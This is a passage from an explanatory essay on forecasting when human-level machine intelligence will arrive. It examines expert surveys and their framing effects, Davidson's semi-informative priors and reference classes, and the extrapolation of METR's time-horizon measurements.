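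Distant dates tend to move further than near ones, so proportions are a fairer comparison. The forecast for HLMI came forward by 13 years out of 38 and the forecast for full automation by 48 out of 142, about a third each. A one-year shift for a task that researchers had expected in eight years is only an eighth. So opinion about the end point changed much more than opinion about the steps on the way. The researchers may have concluded that the later steps would go faster once AI could help with them. Or the news may have changed their general mood, which influences an answer more when there is less to check it against.

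### Tasks and occupations

Occupations consist of tasks, so HLMI should come no earlier than full automation of labour. But the researchers surveyed predicted that HLMI would come first, by 56 years in the latest survey, 69 years in 2023 and more than a century in 2022.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, remarked that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a very high bar, since "every task" includes physical work and the machines must be both better and cheaper than human workers. Respondents who noticed this should have given late dates, but many probably pictured something easier, such as a machine that can do most intellectual work.

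Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that scientific activity continues without major disruption. This assumption is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts. In 2023, the combined HLMI forecast was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 on a straight line between them. The full automation forecast was 10% by 2037. For the assumption to account for the difference, researchers would have to believe that some disaster would stop science first in two out of three futures where HLMI was on course to arrive by 2037, and hardly anyone believes that.

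**The questions that came before.** People who got the question about full automation had just estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They had also named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. (The most popular category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. AI researchers seem to think that jobs like their own will hold out longest.) Someone with a stubborn job in mind will give a later date than someone thinking about work in general. If each of 20 occupations has a 95% chance of being automatable by some year, and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them are is only

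$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

Some respondents may have misread full automation to mean that employers have replaced everyone. The question told them to ignore adoption, but people hurrying through a survey could easily miss that instruction. Employers can take years to adopt what is already feasible. Other respondents may have thought about physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

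The earlier questions and the misreadings seem to be the more likely causes. The team could test the first by shuffling the order of the questions and the second by asking people afterwards what they had pictured. Until someone does, a writer who quotes 2042 without 2098 is reporting the answers to only one of the two wordings, usually the one with the more exciting result.

### Where feasibility comes in

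The AI Impacts surveys ask when HLMI will be feasible, but don't separately ask whether it ever will be. In the fixed-probability format, some doubters typed "never" or "infinity". The team recorded these answers as 100 million years and found that the exact figure didn't affect the results. In the fixed-years format, an answer of 0% for all three periods could mean that the respondent thinks HLMI is impossible or that it is a century away. Every gamma curve also eventually reaches 100%, so the published forecast can't provide the feasibility factor.

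Müller and Bostrom did offer the choice in their survey of 2012 and 2013. For each of three probabilities, their respondents either named a year or ticked "never". Someone who ticks "never" at 90% is saying that the chance of HLMI ever existing is below 90%, so the ticks can be read as answers about feasibility:

| "Never" at | Respondents out of 170 | What the tick implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | Less than a 10% chance that it ever exists |
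| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | Less than an even chance |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | Less than a 90% chance |

About five in six of them therefore put the chance at 90% or more, though they too were told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Müller and Bostrom's target was easier than the AI Impacts one. They also left out the "never" answers when calculating the median years, which makes the dates somewhat earlier than if they had counted everyone.

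Playtech reports that 3.9% of respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought AGI unachievable, close to Müller and Bostrom's 4.1%. Only 2.9% thought AI would never be able to improve itself with little human help. The definitions and the people differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but there is no sign here that large numbers of researchers have ever doubted that machine intelligence is achievable.

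The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about arrival and timing in two separate questions. As calculated earlier, an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050 give about 40% by 2050 and even odds only in about 2057. This treats the median answers as though one person had given them all, which can go wrong. Consider three invented experts:

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
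|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The medians of the first two columns are 0.80 and 0.50, and multiplying them gives 0.40. But the median of the last column, which holds the experts' actual beliefs, is 0.285. The two figures would match if experts who are surer that AGI will come also expect it sooner, because the same person then gives the median answer in every column. Experts' answers probably do tend to follow this pattern, so the error for the real panel may be small. The institute could avoid it by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

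The panel's two answers also fit a very simple forecast. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, at a rate $\lambda$. An 80% chance over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 requires

$$1 - e^{-74\lambda} = 0.8, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 5}{74} \approx 0.022.$$

The probability of arrival reaches half of that 80% when $1 - e^{-\lambda t} = 0.4$, after about 23.5 years, at the end of 2049. Someone who believed only that AGI had roughly a 2% chance of arriving in any year, and an 80% chance of arriving this century, would therefore have given the median expert's date almost exactly. She would also have given a 71% chance of arrival by 2065, assuming arrival by 2100, where the panel gave 75%. The experts may have reasoned in detail about chips and algorithms, but we can't tell that from their combined forecast.

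*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, as well as members of the public, a different population from the one AI Impacts surveys. The panel's members disagree as widely as the AI Impacts respondents do. Sarma and colleagues report that when the panel was asked in 2025 whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

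### Asking researchers to assume it

Some of the survey questions tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. This lets the team ask even people who think HLMI very unlikely what would follow from it. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty.

The team also described the argument for an intelligence explosion and asked how likely it was to be broadly right. Only 29% of respondents put the chance at 61% or higher, while 50% put it at 40% or lower. So in 2016 most of the field expected HLMI to transform technology eventually, but few agreed with I. J. Good that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

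The survey's most quoted question about danger asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It does not assume that advanced AI will come, so each answer includes any doubt the respondent has about that. In the latest survey, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median 10%. A researcher who answers 5% may think that powerful AI is certain to come and fairly safe, or unlikely to come and very dangerous.

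### The people who didn't answer

Nine out of ten people invited to the latest survey didn't take part. For the previous survey, the figure was 85%. A reader called lilly, commenting on a post by Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have bothered to open the previous survey, and that they would have answered differently.

The size of the error depends on two things. If $r$ is the response rate, $m_R$ the average answer of those who responded and $m_N$ the average that the others would have given, then

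$$\text{error} = (1 - r)(m_R - m_N).$$

If the non-respondents would have put the chance of HLMI by 2042 ten points lower than the respondents' 50%, a response rate of 10% would mean a true average of 41% and an error of nine points. Tripling the response rate would still leave an error of seven points. A low response rate therefore matters much less than a large difference between the groups, and causes no error if there is no difference.

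Grace has looked for differences between the people who responded and those who didn't. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people uninterested in risk had little reason to stay away. If the questions had put them off, many should have quit on seeing them, but 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. People who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is strong evidence that activists aren't driving the risk figures. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because people's willingness to answer may depend on their views about timing rather than risk.

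The team also looked up non-respondents and found that people whose first degree was from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as average. Those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier, whereas most critics suspect the opposite. In the latest survey, the team gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two of them gave as one reason that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected such research to have.

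### The researchers in frontier laboratories

Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. These are the researchers who see new systems first. Even so, adding them in proportion to their numbers would barely move the date. Suppose they ought to make up a tenth of the sample and none of them are in it, and suppose they would give HLMI by 2047 an 80% chance where the 2023 respondents gave 50%. Including them raises the average to

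$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 53\%.$$

In the 2023 forecast, the probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so adding three points makes the date about a year and a half earlier.

The absence matters more to someone who thinks that people at the frontier know better and that their forecasts should get more weight. Portfolio notes that on the institute's panel the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading laboratories. People closer to the work expect faster progress. This may be because they know more, or because optimists take such jobs and have money at stake once they do, and a survey can't show which explanation is right.

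Broad surveys of AI researchers include few insiders from the leading labs, and interviews with insiders have their own sampling problems. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes video interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts, and acknowledges that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say and that too many came from safety teams.

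### What the answers are evidence of

The surveys are direct evidence of what published AI researchers believe, which is enough to settle some disputes. Grace points out that people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. A survey can refute that claim even if every forecast in it turns out wrong. It can also refute the claim that the field agrees on a date.

As evidence about the future, the answers are only as good as the link between what researchers believe and what will happen. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting, but they note that averaging many poor guesses can give a fairly good one. Averaging cancels errors that differ from person to person. It leaves alone any error that the respondents share. If the shared error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and the personal errors have a standard deviation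 of $\sigma_p$ and are independent, the average of $n$ people's dates has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{n}}.$$

If the error that all respondents share is 15 years and their individual errors are typically 30 years, figures chosen only for illustration, the combined forecast of 50 respondents will typically be off by 15.6 years, and that of 1,580 respondents by 15.0. Beyond the first few dozen respondents, adding more gives a more accurate picture of researchers' views but hardly improves the forecast.

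The shared error is probably large. Changing the question format doubled the average respondent's predicted wait, and asking about occupations instead of tasks added more than half a century. The field's overall forecast also moved by 13 years in fourteen months, so at least one of the two dates was off by six and a half years or more, even though each averaged hundreds of answers.

Opinions change so quickly that even the latest figures are old. Researchers answered in December 2024, and the results were published 21 months later. The forecast had come forward by five years in the fourteen months before the survey. If it had kept moving at that rate, it would have reached about 2034 or 2035 by the day the team published 2042. The trend can't be extrapolated for long, because by about 2028 it would have researchers saying that HLMI had already arrived. The Cybernews poll is more recent, but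 it was tiny and its target was much easier, so it can't show how far opinion in the field has moved since 2024.

Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates. She argues that governments have to guess about the future whenever they decide to hurry or restrain a technology, and that the guesses of many informed people are usually better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. This is a reason to consult the surveys, but it doesn't settle how far to adjust them. That requires a record of how accurate such forecasts have been. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months.

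## Base rates and the choice of comparison

A forecaster who doubts that AI researchers know when machine intelligence will come can count past cases instead of relying on their opinions, but she has to decide which cases to count. That choice alone can move her estimate of the chance of success in the next ten years from well under 1% to over 12%.

### Seventy failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His method works equally well for something that has never happened. Treat each year since the Dartmouth project of 1956 as one attempt to build machine intelligence, with the same unknown chance $p$ of success each time. Suppose that at the start every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$, so a run of failures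 makes low values of $p$ more credible, and the average value of $p$ becomes

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/\big((n+1)(n+2)\big)}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. The years from 1957 to 2026 give $n = 70$, so the chance of success next year is 1/72. (About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll would object that the run of failures has already ended.) The chance of ten more failures is

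$$\frac{71}{72} \times \frac{72}{73} \times \cdots \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{71}{81} \approx 0.877,$$

which leaves 12.3% for success within ten years.

In 1956, before any attempts ($n = 0$), the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten, forecasts that nobody should have believed. The ten-year figure also depends on how an attempt is defined, even when the facts about AI stay the same. It falls to 83% if an attempt is two years' work and rises to 99% if it is one month's.

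Davidson's (2021) report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, kept Laplace's method but changed the starting point. (A prior is the probability someone holds before looking at the evidence in question.) He was forecasting AGI, by which he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money.

One can read Laplace's rule as a simple fraction of successes, provided that one adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the record. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures. If $f$ is the chance of success on the first attempt, and $f = 1/100$, he starts with one success and 99 failures. After $n$ real failures, the chance on the next attempt is

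$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f},$$

and the chance of success within the next $m$ attempts is

$$\frac{m}{n + 1/f + m - 1}.$$

Laplace's rule is the case $f = 1/2$. With $n = 70$ and $m = 10$, choosing $f = 1/100$ gives 5.6%, and $f = 1/300$ gives 2.6%.

### Where the first number comes from

The forecast now depends on $f$, which Davidson took from four sets of past cases. The last column applies his formula to the 70 failures up to 2026.

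| Past cases | Chance in the first year | Within ten years of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build | 1/3000 at the least; 1/300 cautiously; 1/50 optimistically | 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
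| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson thought the ambitious technologies were the most relevant comparison. He listed eleven that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years, and then adjusted for the bias of listing only successes. He used the transformative technologies of 2020 to check the method. He estimated that scientists were pursuing about ten of them and that the expected number to arrive in a decade was below 0.5, so a value of $f$ that predicted several would have to be wrong. The conjectures have the best data, although they resemble AI the least.

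He had no formula for combining the four arguments, all of which he called fairly weak. He settled on 1/300 and said that a reasonable person could choose a value three or more times higher or lower. With $f = 1/300$, the chance of AGI reaches one half after 299 years, in 2255.

The model's most useful result is that decades of failed attempts do little to lower the forecast of someone who already thought AGI was very hard. Under Laplace's rule, 70 failures cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. If the starting chance $f$ is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370, because anyone who thought the problem that hard expected to see 70 failures anyway. Someone who now gives AGI less than a 1% chance in the next ten years needs an $f$ below about 1/920, so her pessimism comes almost entirely from what she would have believed in 1956.

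Counting failures from an earlier date lowers the forecast less than the number of added years suggests, because there was very little technological progress in most of those years. One could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since then, and count nearly 7,000 years of failure instead of 70. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the whole period before 1956 was equivalent to between about 140 and 220 modern years, and his estimate for 2036 fell from 4.2% to about 3%.

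### Counting effort instead of years

A year is an odd unit for a field that keeps growing, so Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one attempt. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3% a year, and the number of AI papers by about 11%. Growth at 11% passes through

$$\frac{\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.043} \approx 2.5$$

times as many 1% steps each year. One year of AI research therefore counts as two and a half ordinary ones, which turns 70 failures into 175 and the next ten attempts into 25. If $f = 1/300$ and that growth continues, the ten-year chance roughly doubles, from 2.6% to 5.0%. Under Laplace's rule it barely moves, from 12.3% to 12.4%, because there the real failures swamp the imaginary ones and grow by the same factor as the attempts to come.

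He also tried counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as attempts. To convert computing into research, he used figures from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given score 44-fold in seven years, or five and a half doublings, while total research roughly doubled. So he counted five doublings of computing as one doubling of research. Computing had grown enormously by 2020, and he expected it to keep growing quickly, so the following years contained many attempts.

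| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson averaged these, gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His estimates for 2036 ranged from 1% to 18%.

These figures are now out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, his 8% should fall to 4.6%. But his cautious assumption about computing was that the largest training run would cost 100 million dollars by 2036, and Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Davidson has since modelled AI research directly, including in the Forethought paper on software progress with a fixed stock of chips.

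### Objections to the attempts

Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains the model with diagrams. Under the copy on LessWrong, *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a reader objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial", let alone give it a probability, and called the approach useless. He is right that nobody tried to build AGI in 1957, failed, and tried again on New Year's Day. But Davidson can drop the attempts and keep the curve. With no failures yet, his formula gives a probability of

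$$\frac{t}{t + 1/f - 1}$$

that AGI arrives within $t$ years of the start. This rises quickly at first and then flattens, with even odds at $1/f - 1$ years, and one can read $f$ as nothing more than a guess about that halfway date. The curve still has its highest yearly chance at the very beginning, which is silly. Davidson tested versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, so that early success is unlikely. If he held the chance of success in the first century fixed, they gave slightly higher figures for 2036.

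People also disagree about whether computing power deserves so much weight. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Carl Shulman argued that it does, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a steady supply of researchers still produces new algorithms, and asked whether the image classifiers of the 1990s could match modern ones, however much computing power they were given.

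Any exchange rate like Davidson's depends on the standard of performance at which one measures it. Chess figures from Paul Christiano, another commenter, illustrate this and help explain the disagreement. To win the 1995 computer chess championship, modern software would need about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would make the winning program's computing far more than 1,000 times cheaper. By that standard, hardware looks much more important. If the goal is to play as well as the programs of 2015, the new algorithms look indispensable, because the old software can't reach that level on any realistic machine.

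A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a post introducing Davidson's work, suggests counting people instead. If the number of people interested in AI timelines grows exponentially until AGI arrives, about half of everyone who will ever be interested lives during the last doubling, so someone interested now should expect to be in that half. This applies the self-sampling assumption again, this time to forecasters. The argument implies that AGI is close, but it would have implied the same in 1970, when very few people were interested. Growth might also stop because people get bored, in which case the large final group would have lived just before interest faded rather than just before AGI.

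### Four sets of past cases

In the nineteenth century, the philosopher John Venn gave an example of what philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose that nine out of ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, but nine out of ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so he can't predict from either figure how he would fare there. The problem is worse for machine intelligence, because a doctor could in time collect records of Englishmen with tuberculosis, but there can be only one first machine intelligence.

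**Failed predictions of AI.** The record critics often cite, seventy years of wrong forecasts of machine intelligence, is weaker evidence about whether it can be built than it sounds. Until an event happens, every prediction whose date has passed has failed, and this was also true of powered flight in November 1903. The failures are some evidence about the people making predictions, but how much depends on how one counts them. In Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 15 predictions had already passed their dates. If each counts separately, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/17 chance, or 6%, of being right.

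Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, cites a historical review that found one main burst of excitement about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow jobs. If all the early predictions were one shared mistake, they count as one failure, and Laplace's rule gives a 1/3 chance of success next time. Counting them as several failures would give a lower figure. Neither figure deserves much trust, but they differ only because of what is counted as a single failure.

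The successful research projects on Davidson's list of ambitious goals took a median of 75 years, which would put machine intelligence in 2031 if counted from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. This is weak evidence for that date because the list includes only successes. If it also included an equal number of goals that nobody ever reached, it might have no median at all. Davidson tried to correct for the missing failures by putting the chance of success within a century at 25%, but he had to guess how many failures there were.

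**General-purpose technologies.** Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust estimates of the probability of extinction, compare AI to electricity and the internet in a 2025 essay. They count technologies that transform society as "normal". In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as the model and expects AI's effects to unfold "over decades". Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took new buildings, new habits and a generation of managers.

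This comparison is mostly about deployment, so it is of little help in predicting when a capable machine will exist. How well it applies also depends on what caused the old delay. People had to redesign the factories, and a machine that could do engineers' work could help with that, but it couldn't so easily speed up a regulator or gain a hospital's trust.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual effects don't show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. That seems right, since a very unusual technology could also have gradual effects at first. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison. When engines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is unclear what they would move to if machines replaced brains as well. This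 is a strong argument about jobs but a weaker one about speed, because a machine could replace something no earlier machine had replaced and still take thirty years to spread.

**Changes in the rate of economic growth.** In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson described the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes. The economy took about 200,000 years to double under hunting and gathering and about 900 under farming, and has taken decades or less since the Industrial Revolution. Each mode grew roughly a hundred or more times faster than the one before, and Hanson concluded that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

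The economy's growth mode has changed twice in about two million years, which gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 for any decade if we count by calendar time. Hanson counted by growth instead, and found that each mode multiplied the economy by a few hundred before the next took over. The world economy has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, so it might grow another two- to fivefold before the next change. At 3% a year that takes between 23 and 54 years, which would put the change somewhere between 2049 and 2080. The same historical record therefore gives a negligible chance of a change in the next few decades when counted by calendar time, and a substantial chance when counted by growth.

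Two changes are far too few to establish a pattern. Economists also disagree about whether growth came in separate modes or sped up continuously. Karnofsky cites a model of continuous acceleration that projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, though its author warns that it can't fully account for a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution. Growth has also held fairly steady for two centuries, and it has slowed in the richest countries. Even if a new mode is coming, this comparison doesn't show that AI will cause it.

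### Choosing before seeing the answer

With this many comparisons available, a forecaster can find one to support almost anything. Someone who expects AI soon will pick Hanson's modes, and someone who doesn't will pick failed predictions. Choosing a comparison always takes judgement, but some habits make it harder to choose one just because it gives the answer the forecaster wants.

The most useful way to choose a comparison is to ask what produced the frequency in the past cases and whether the same cause is present in this one. Restaurants close because margins are thin, and a new restaurant faces the same thin margins, so it makes sense to apply their failure rate to it. Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factories had to be rebuilt, so it is a good comparison for uses of AI that require a business to rebuild and a poor one for uses that need only a software update. Nobody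 knows why mathematical conjectures took as long to resolve as they did, so there is little reason to think that AI should take as long.

A forecaster can also test her rule on questions where she has no favourite answer. Davidson did this when he asked how many other transformative technologies his method would predict. He also wanted someone to list the things people in 1920 thought would matter later in the century, and check how well the method would have forecast them. Someone who would use "most predictions fail" against AI but not against fusion power, or the reverse, is choosing the rule for the answer it gives.

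She can also keep several comparisons and adjust their weights using the record. Suppose she starts by giving equal weight to three values of $f$. The probability of 70 failures under each is $(1/f - 1)/(70 + 1/f - 1)$. She multiplies each starting weight by this probability, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1.

| $f$ | Weight at the start | Chance of 70 failures | Weight in 2026 | Ten-year chance |
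|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 33.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 33.3% | 58.6% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 33.3% | 81.0% | 57.5% | 2.6% |

A simple average of the last column is 6.9%. With the weights for 2026 it is 4.0%, because Laplace's starting point gave success such a high probability that the failures have reduced its weight to almost nothing. Davidson used the same method for his overall figure. The method gives less weight to a comparison that has already predicted badly, but it can't distinguish between two comparisons that both allowed for a long wait, which are the ones people argue about.

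### The burden of proof

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", as the astronomer Carl Sagan liked to put it. Applied to machine intelligence, this means that anyone who predicts it within decades had better have very good arguments, while a doubter needs none. Bayes' theorem makes the rule exact if one writes it with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

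$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false})}.$$

If a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, bringing it to even odds takes evidence that is about 1,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The strength of evidence needed depends on the starting probability, so a dispute about who has the burden of proof is a dispute about that probability.

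Extraordinary evidence can look ordinary. The odds against any particular set of lottery numbers are millions to one, yet people believe the newspaper that prints them. Newspapers make mistakes, but they very rarely print that particular set by mistake.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote his 2021 post to answer this demand. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He mainly meant AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. At first, he had found such claims too wild. He thinks people who react this way usually have a simple comparison in mind, as when someone hears that a start-up will be the next Google and thinks of all the start-ups that weren't. So he looked for the comparison that would make his forecast look absurd.

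Karnofsky thought the objection from low base rates was strongest against a larger claim, that this could be the most important century in history, to which he gave a probability of 15% to 30%. Depending on how long people have existed and how long they will last, there may be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior is below one in ten million. He replies that a civilisation with such a future is still extremely near its beginning, when its course may be unusually open, and that a more sensible prior is about 1 in 1,000, though he concedes that this is still about a hundred times too low to support his estimate. He then adds evidence unrelated to AI, for example that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history and can't keep growing at this rate for more than about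 80 centuries.

For transformative AI itself, he relies mainly on Davidson. Moving from Davidson's priors to Karnofsky's own figures takes much less evidence than the slogan suggests:

| By | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's estimate | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The ratios are only approximate because, as Karnofsky notes, AGI and transformative AI aren't quite the same target. A ratio of 8 imposes a real but fairly small burden of proof. In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he described such priors as "basically about rebutting the idea that there's a giant burden of proof". They do that well, but they offer little positive support for expecting AI soon, and he doesn't claim that they do.

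The weak point is that $f$ came from judgement, and Davidson worked for the organisation that Karnofsky helped to run, a connection Karnofsky discloses. With $f = 1/3000$, the lowest value Davidson thought defensible, the prior for 2100 would have been 2.5%, and reaching two-thirds would take evidence about 77 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a critical check of a companion post, judged his probabilities reasonable given the technical reports behind them, but that judgement does not test the reports' own assumptions.

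A doubter who gives AGI only a 1% chance by 2100 needs an $f$ of about 1/7,250 under the same formula. In 1956, she would have had to think that AGI had an even chance of taking more than seven thousand years. She might be right, but that is a strong claim about a young field, and the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence applies to it too.

Karnofsky's last argument is that some people presumably do live in the most important century, so we should distrust any reasoning that would reliably convince them that they don't. A rule such as "never believe that your own time is special" would fail in the case where it mattered most. This argument proves too little by itself, since assuming that you haven't won the lottery is also wrong only for the winner, and it is still a good assumption. But the winner can correct that assumption by checking her ticket. Similarly, a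 low prior is harmless as long as the person who holds it will look at evidence and change her mind in response.

### When to measure instead

Once Apple has announced the next iPhone's release date, people don't forecast it from the history of consumer electronics. Davidson says that priors like his also stop being useful when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. His example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose steadily for decades.

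In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues judge most earlier forecasts of AI ineffective but make an exception for a famous one about chess. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who applied Laplace's rule at the end of 1995, counting every year since Simon and Newell's 1957 lecture as a failure, would have had 38 failures and given a machine only about a 5% chance of succeeding in the next two years.

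The chess forecast worked because programs and people were rated on the same scale. A rating predicts who will beat whom, and the target was beating Kasparov. The forecast also had to extend the trend line only a short distance. Machine intelligence has no such rating, and the nearest thing to one is the time horizon.

METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

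$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work in human hours. The AI may finish in minutes.

A 50% success rate is low for most jobs. With an illustrative value of $b = 0.87$, tasks must be about a fifth as long for the system to succeed 80% of the time, so a 16-hour horizon at 50% success becomes about three hours at 80%.

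GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon grew 206-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, or 7.7 doublings in 35 months, one every four and a half months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but later readings by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic give about four months.

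METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could establish only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above that unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires failures that show where success falls off, and when a system completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few results from the longest ones. The 16-hour limit is about two working days, and most projects that people would call a job take much longer.

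Extending the line from 16 hours in March 2026 gives these dates for tasks that take a person a month (167 hours) or a year (2,000 hours):

| Doubling time | A month's work | A year's work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |

Small measurement errors matter less than the choice of trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which cut recent horizons by up to 20%. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% cut delays every forecast date by about six weeks. Assuming a seven-month doubling time instead delays the date when AI can complete a year-long task by nearly two years. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revisit their plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. On any of these trends, that would happen before the end of 2027, if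 a 50% success rate is enough.

The extrapolation depends on assumptions that the measurements can't justify. It assumes that money and computing power will keep growing, or that something will replace them. It also assumes that tasks that take a month are hard in the same way as tasks that take a day, but a month's work often involves changing instructions, other people and mistakes that nobody notices for weeks. METR needs tasks it can score, which favours work with a clear finish. Most importantly, somebody has to decide what horizon would amount to machine intelligence. A system that could do a year of programming still might not be able to nurse a patient or run a school, and HLMI includes both.

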